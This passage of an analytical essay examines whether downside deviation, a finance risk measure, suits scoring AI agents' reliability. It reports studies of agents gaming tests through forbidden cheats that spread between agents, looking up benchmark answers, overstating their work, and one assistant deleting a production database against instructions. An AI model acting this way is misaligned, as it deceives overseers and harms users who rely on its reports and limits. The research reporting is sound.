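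To estimate DD, a tester could run every task five times, then run any task with at least one failure 20 more times and score it on only those 20 runs. Tasks with five successes would count as having no shortfall. For the agent with a success rate of 0.95 on every task, 23% of tasks would need the extra runs. The test would average 9.5 runs per task and give a DD of about 0.009, compared with 0.036 from running every task ten times.

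This design misses some weak tasks. A task with a true success rate of 0.80 passes the first stage a third of the time and then adds nothing to the score. For an agent with a true success rate of 0.80 on every task, these omissions happen to offset most of the remaining upward bias, and the reported DD is 0.109 when the true value is 0.10. A user who wants to find every weak task as well as score the agent would need more runs in the first stage.

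## Which assumptions from finance fail for agents?

Downside deviation (DD) may not mean the same thing for an agent as for a fund, even with enough runs to measure it exactly. Investment returns have no upper limit, are recorded month by month and measure how much money the investor gained or lost. Success rates have none of these properties. Some of these differences only make DD less useful, while others can make it misleading.

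### Success rates stop at 1

A shareholder can lose at most 100% but can gain any amount. Much of the case for downside deviation in finance is that it ignores large gains, whereas standard deviation counts a year like Oracle's 289.8% return as risk. An agent's success rate cannot exceed 1. With a floor of 0.95, the success rate on a task can be 95 percentage points below the floor but only five above it, so downside deviation has very little upside to exclude.

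The average squared distance from the floor, counting both directions, shows how little:

variance between tasks + (mean − floor)² = DD² + average squared excess above the floor

With a floor of 0.95, no excess can be larger than 0.05, so the last term is at most 0.0025. The mean and variance therefore determine DD² to within 0.0025. With a floor of 0.80, the margin is 0.04, 16 times as wide.

On the desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a DD of 0.330 at a floor of 0.95. The symmetric distance, which is the square root of the left side of the equation, is 0.334. At a floor of 0.80, the DD is 0.277 and the symmetric distance is 0.332. When the floor is high, the two measures differ noticeably only for agents that nearly meet it. For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs for half its tasks and on every run for the rest has a DD of 0.035 and a symmetric distance of 0.050 at a floor of 0.95.

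Many tasks also have an observed success rate of 0 or 1. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to software security flaws, GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of 250 tasks. It passed all four on 138 tasks, none on 68, and had mixed results on only 44. If every success rate were 0 or 1, DD would rank agents as the mean does. But DD might still distinguish Astra from Claude Opus 5.5. Their means were within three points of each other, but Opus had mixed results on 66 tasks and failed every attempt on only 52.

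### Tasks have no calendar

Analysts often measure a fund's risk from monthly returns and multiply by √12 to get a yearly figure. This works for standard deviation if monthly returns are independent and equally variable, because their variances add up. A year then has 12 times the variance of a month and √12 times the standard deviation. Lo (2002) shows in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that, even in finance, multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 gives the correct annual ratio only under very special circumstances.

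The rule fails for DD even if the months are independent. A fund that is equally likely to gain 3% or lose 1% each month, with a target of zero, has a monthly DD of √(0.5 × 1²) = 0.71%, which the rule converts to 2.4% a year. But the fund loses money over a year only if at least 10 of the 12 months are bad, so its true yearly DD is 0.69% if monthly returns are added without compounding.

If the fund instead gains 1% or loses 3%, the rule gives 7.3% and the true figure is 13.8%. The average return grows in proportion to the number of months, but the variation around it grows only with the square root of that number. The rule therefore overstates risk for a fund that usually beats its target and understates it for one that usually misses.

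Oeuvray and Junod (2018), in *On Time Scaling of Semivariance in a Jump-Diffusion Process*, modelled returns as small continuous movements with occasional jumps and derived an exact formula for the semivariance. They concluded that the square-root-of-time rule is a poor approximation, and found errors in both directions for an index of high-yield American corporate bonds. Kidd quotes an example from the hedge fund analyst Amelia Hopkins, in which the S&P 500 had a monthly DD of 3.71% from 2001 to 2010, measured against a target of 5% a year. Multiplying by √12 gives an annual DD of 12.84%, but calculating it from the ten yearly returns, only four of which were below 5%, gives a very different number. Hopkins adds that analysts' software makes the conversion anyway.

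Downside deviation (DD) across an agent's tasks has no time period, so there is nothing to annualise. Multiplying it by √12, as is done for monthly returns, can give an impossible result. Agent D, which fails two of its ten tasks on every attempt, has a DD of 0.358 at a floor of 0.80. Multiplying by √12 gives 1.24, but DD can never exceed the floor.

A user can create a time series by recording the agent's success rate each week, but chance inflates the DD of that series when there are few runs. If an agent's underlying success rate equals a floor of 0.90, its weekly DD would be about 0.05 with 20 jobs a week and 0.005 with 2,000. Two customers with the same agent and the same floor would therefore report scores that differ tenfold because one runs more jobs.

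An agent's success rate also depends on its mix of tasks. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of ride-booking tasks, pools 72 attempts at each task from 24 models. Success ranged from 12.5% on the hardest task to 87.5% on the easiest. An agent with those two rates would succeed on 72.5% of its jobs in a week when a fifth were the hard task and the rest were the easy one. If the hard task made up two fifths of jobs the next week, the rate would fall to 57.5%. A user with a floor of 60% would record a shortfall in the second week, though the agent had not changed. To avoid this, the user can calculate each task's rate separately and apply the same task weights every week.

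### Somebody chooses the test

The person who tests an agent chooses the test tasks, whereas a fund's record contains every month, whoever analyses it. Fund managers can shape that record, for example by selling options that bring in steady income until a crash, but they cannot leave out a bad month. Milletarì and Kundu separate the task weights, which come from how often somebody selects each task, from the success rates, which come from the agent.

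If the tester cut the weight of agent A's one weak task from 10% to 1%, its DD at a floor of 0.80 would fall from 0.095 to 0.03.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* shows that the choice of tasks can matter more than anything else. Across all its experiments, one small coding agent and its modified versions attempted 263 tasks, 6 to 31 times each, and never solved 59% of them. On the main set of 128 tasks, even the most successful modification left the number of solved runs unchanged on 93. With a floor of 0.80, the 83 tasks that the unmodified agent never solved would alone put its DD at 0.64 or more. A tester who removed those tasks as too hard for a small agent would eliminate that contribution. Removing them might be sensible for a user who would never assign such tasks, but it would mislead one who does.

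Tests can also be unintentionally easier than the work. When Princeton's researchers audited their GAIA tests, they found that agents could look up the correct answers. A file in a folder open to the agent contained the answer, the paths of attached files revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers closed these routes before producing their final results. Success achieved by looking up the answer doesn't show whether an agent can do work that has no answer sheet.

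Even a representative test describes the agent only as it was on the day of the test. The supplier may later replace the model, and Rabanser and colleagues list other changes that deployed agents face, such as migrated databases, new data formats and updated tool libraries. They recommend repeating tests periodically to catch a gradual decline. Funds also change as managers leave and markets move, but an investor automatically gets a new return every month. An agent's user often has no grader for daily work and may not notice that the success rate has dropped.

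Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest how large such a drop could be. When they reworded the instructions, the agent with the best overall reliability score kept 84% of its accuracy, and the 15 agents ranged from 76% to 96%. An agent that succeeded on exactly 90% of test runs would have no shortfall at a floor of 0.90. If it then lost 16% of those successes because real users phrase things differently, its success rate would fall to about 76%.

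### Failures that arrive together

Statistical formulas for funds often assume that one month's return is unrelated to the next. Lo found that, for hedge funds, this assumption can overstate the annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%. Correcting for the relationship between months greatly changed the funds' rankings. Kidd explains that funds with rarely traded assets may have to value them at old prices, so a sudden loss appears gradually in their reported returns. If a fund loses 12% in one month but reports it as 4% in each of three months, the sum of squared shortfalls below zero is 48 instead of 144, and DD is 42% too low.

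Runs of an agent can depend on one another too, although pass^k assumes they don't. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, adds that the setup has to stay fixed. In daily use, thousands of runs may rely on the same model, login service and database, and if one of these breaks, the runs fail together.

Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 jobs a day, spread over ten tasks, and requires a success rate of 0.90. On 19 days out of 20, the agent succeeds on 98% of runs of every task. On the twentieth, a tool that all the tasks use is down and every run fails. Each task's average success rate is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, which is above the required 0.90, so the downside deviation over tasks is zero.

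| | Common fault | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on each task | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Failures on 19 days out of 20 | about 20 | about 69 |
| Failures on the twentieth day | 1,000 | about 69 |
| DD over tasks, floor 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| DD over days, floor 0.90 | 0.20 | close to 0 |

The daily downside deviation (DD) is √(0.05 × 0.90²) = 0.20. An agent with the same averages but independent failures would almost never have a day below 0.90. A firm with staff to repair 100 failures a day could cope with that agent indefinitely, but the first agent would overwhelm them about once a month. Testing everything in one day would miss the fault 19 times out of 20, however many runs the tester made. Spreading the runs over several weeks and calculating DD by day as well as by task gives a better chance of seeing it.

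In the Princeton tests, for example, the agents failed every task with an Excel file before the audit because their harness lacked one software component. Treating those failures as independent would have counted the same fault once for each task.

Using a second agent as a backup may not help much if both agents use the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of agents on the same missions. In pairs built on a single model, one agent failed 39.4% of missions and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. In some tests the first agent handed its work to the second, so the first agent's mistakes could have caused both to fail. The link between failures was weakest for agents that worked in parallel on models from different suppliers, but even for these pairs, the odds that one agent failed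 were about 18 times higher on missions where the other failed.

Some of this overlap probably reflects hard missions rather than a shared fault. *CWE-bench* reports similar overlap among three leading agents. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each failed all four attempts on 52 to 57 of the 250 tasks. If those failures had been unrelated, all three agents would have failed on about three of the same tasks, but they did so on 24. Together the agents solved 226 tasks, compared with 198 for the best agent alone, but a user would need a way to tell which agent's repair was correct.

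Agents can also influence each other directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automated tests was faulty. Agents could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw only honest work in a shared team record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted.

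In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A success rate from tests on a single agent would not predict this behaviour. An automated grader that relied on the faulty test would record every cheat as a success, so downside deviation would improve as cheating spread.

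It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### No borrowing, and only a rough equivalent of cash

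An investor who finds a fund too risky can keep part of the money in cash, and one who wants a higher return can borrow to buy more of the fund. In an example from *Portfolios of Two Assets*, an investor borrows enough to hold 50% more of a risky asset, which raises the expected return to 12% and the standard deviation to 22.5%. These figures fit a borrowing rate of 6% and an asset with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 15%. The Sharpe ratio is then 0.27 both without borrowing, (10 − 6) / 15, and with it, (12 − 6) / 22.5.

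Because the ratio stays the same, it can rank funds for both cautious and bold investors. Mixing an investment with cash can also settle a comparison in which neither option initially dominates. Kroll and colleagues describe one investment that returns anything from 0% to 20% with equal probability and another that returns anything from 5% to 10%. Neither dominates, because the first has the higher average and the second has the better worst case. But if cash earns 7.2%, a mixture of 30% in the first investment and 70% in cash returns between 5.04% and 11.04%, which is higher than the second investment's return at every percentile.

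The Sortino ratio loses this property when the target differs from the risk-free rate. Hoechner, Reichling and Schulze (2017), in *Pitfalls of Downside Performance Measures with Arbitrary Targets*, show that this can reverse the ranking of investments. They conclude that asset managers should use such measures only with the risk-free rate as the target. Kroll and colleagues add that managers can raise their scores without picking better shares, by holding more shares when the target is above that rate and fewer when it is below.

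An agent's floor comes from the cost of failures or from a rule, so it need not equal the success rate of the user's fallback. Sending some tasks to a fallback system is like holding part of a portfolio in cash, but there is no equivalent of borrowing to invest more. Suppose agent C succeeds on 80% of runs of every task and the fallback succeeds on 50%. By portfolio arithmetic, 150% of C minus 50% of the fallback would give a success rate of 0.95, but nobody can assign the fallback a negative number of tasks. Giving C more work increases both successes and failures and leaves its success rate at 0.80.

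Retrying is the closest equivalent to borrowing to invest more in a low-risk fund, but it helps agent C and not agent D, whose two failing tasks still fail. So no single multiplier describes what a user can do with every agent, and a ratio designed for investors who can scale any fund up or down loses its main justification.

### A failed run does not state the loss

A score of 0 records that an agent's run failed but not how much harm the failure did, whereas a return of −20% measures how much an investor lost. The same score could go to an agent that produced a draft nobody sent and to one that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, as Rabanser and colleagues recount of an AI assistant from the software company Replit.

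Two agents that each succeed on 95% of runs have no shortfall below a 90% floor. Over 1,000 runs, each fails about 50 times. If each of the first agent's failures costs $5, the total is about $250. If 1 in 100 of the second agent's failures destroys data worth $100,000, its expected cost is about $50,000. Multiplying each agent's shortfall by its average cost per failure would not distinguish them, because both shortfalls are zero.

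Rabanser and colleagues measure harm separately. On the airline tasks, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who try to get around the rules. It rates each violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a task counts at the weight of its worst violation. The formula is:

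safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

One agent on the Princeton tracker committed no violation on 94% of tasks. Its harm score, which is 1 minus the average severity, is 0.47. The agent's safety score is therefore 1 − 0.06 × 0.53 = 0.97.

The researchers exclude safety from their overall reliability score. They say that including it would hide catastrophes, such as when an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

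This protects the safety score from the other scores, but the safety score is itself an average. The agent in their example would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. A score of 0.97 can mean high-severity violations on 3% of tasks or low-severity ones on 12%. The worst violation also counts only four times as much as the mildest, though a deleted database may be thousands of times worse than a small overcharge. A user who cares about rare disasters would learn more from the number of high-severity violations than from the combined score.

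Scoring agents only against a required success rate also misses harm they cause while completing their tasks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in a clean environment and again with several hazards, such as planted instructions and faulty tools. The share of runs with collateral damage rose from 1.5% to 20.0%. Agents that mishandled a tool fault did not always fail the task, but 41.3% of the runs with a mishandled fault produced a duplicate effect (for example, a second payment for the same order). The share of runs in which agents overstated what they had done rose from 27.4% to 61.4%, so users could not rely on the agents to report the damage.

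Engineers' limits on dangerous failures are far stricter than any floor in this comparison. Rabanser and colleagues cite the top level of an industrial safety standard, which requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent meets this limit, a tester would need about 300,000 independent runs without a dangerous failure. Keeping backups and denying the agent permission to delete the database is more practical for most users.
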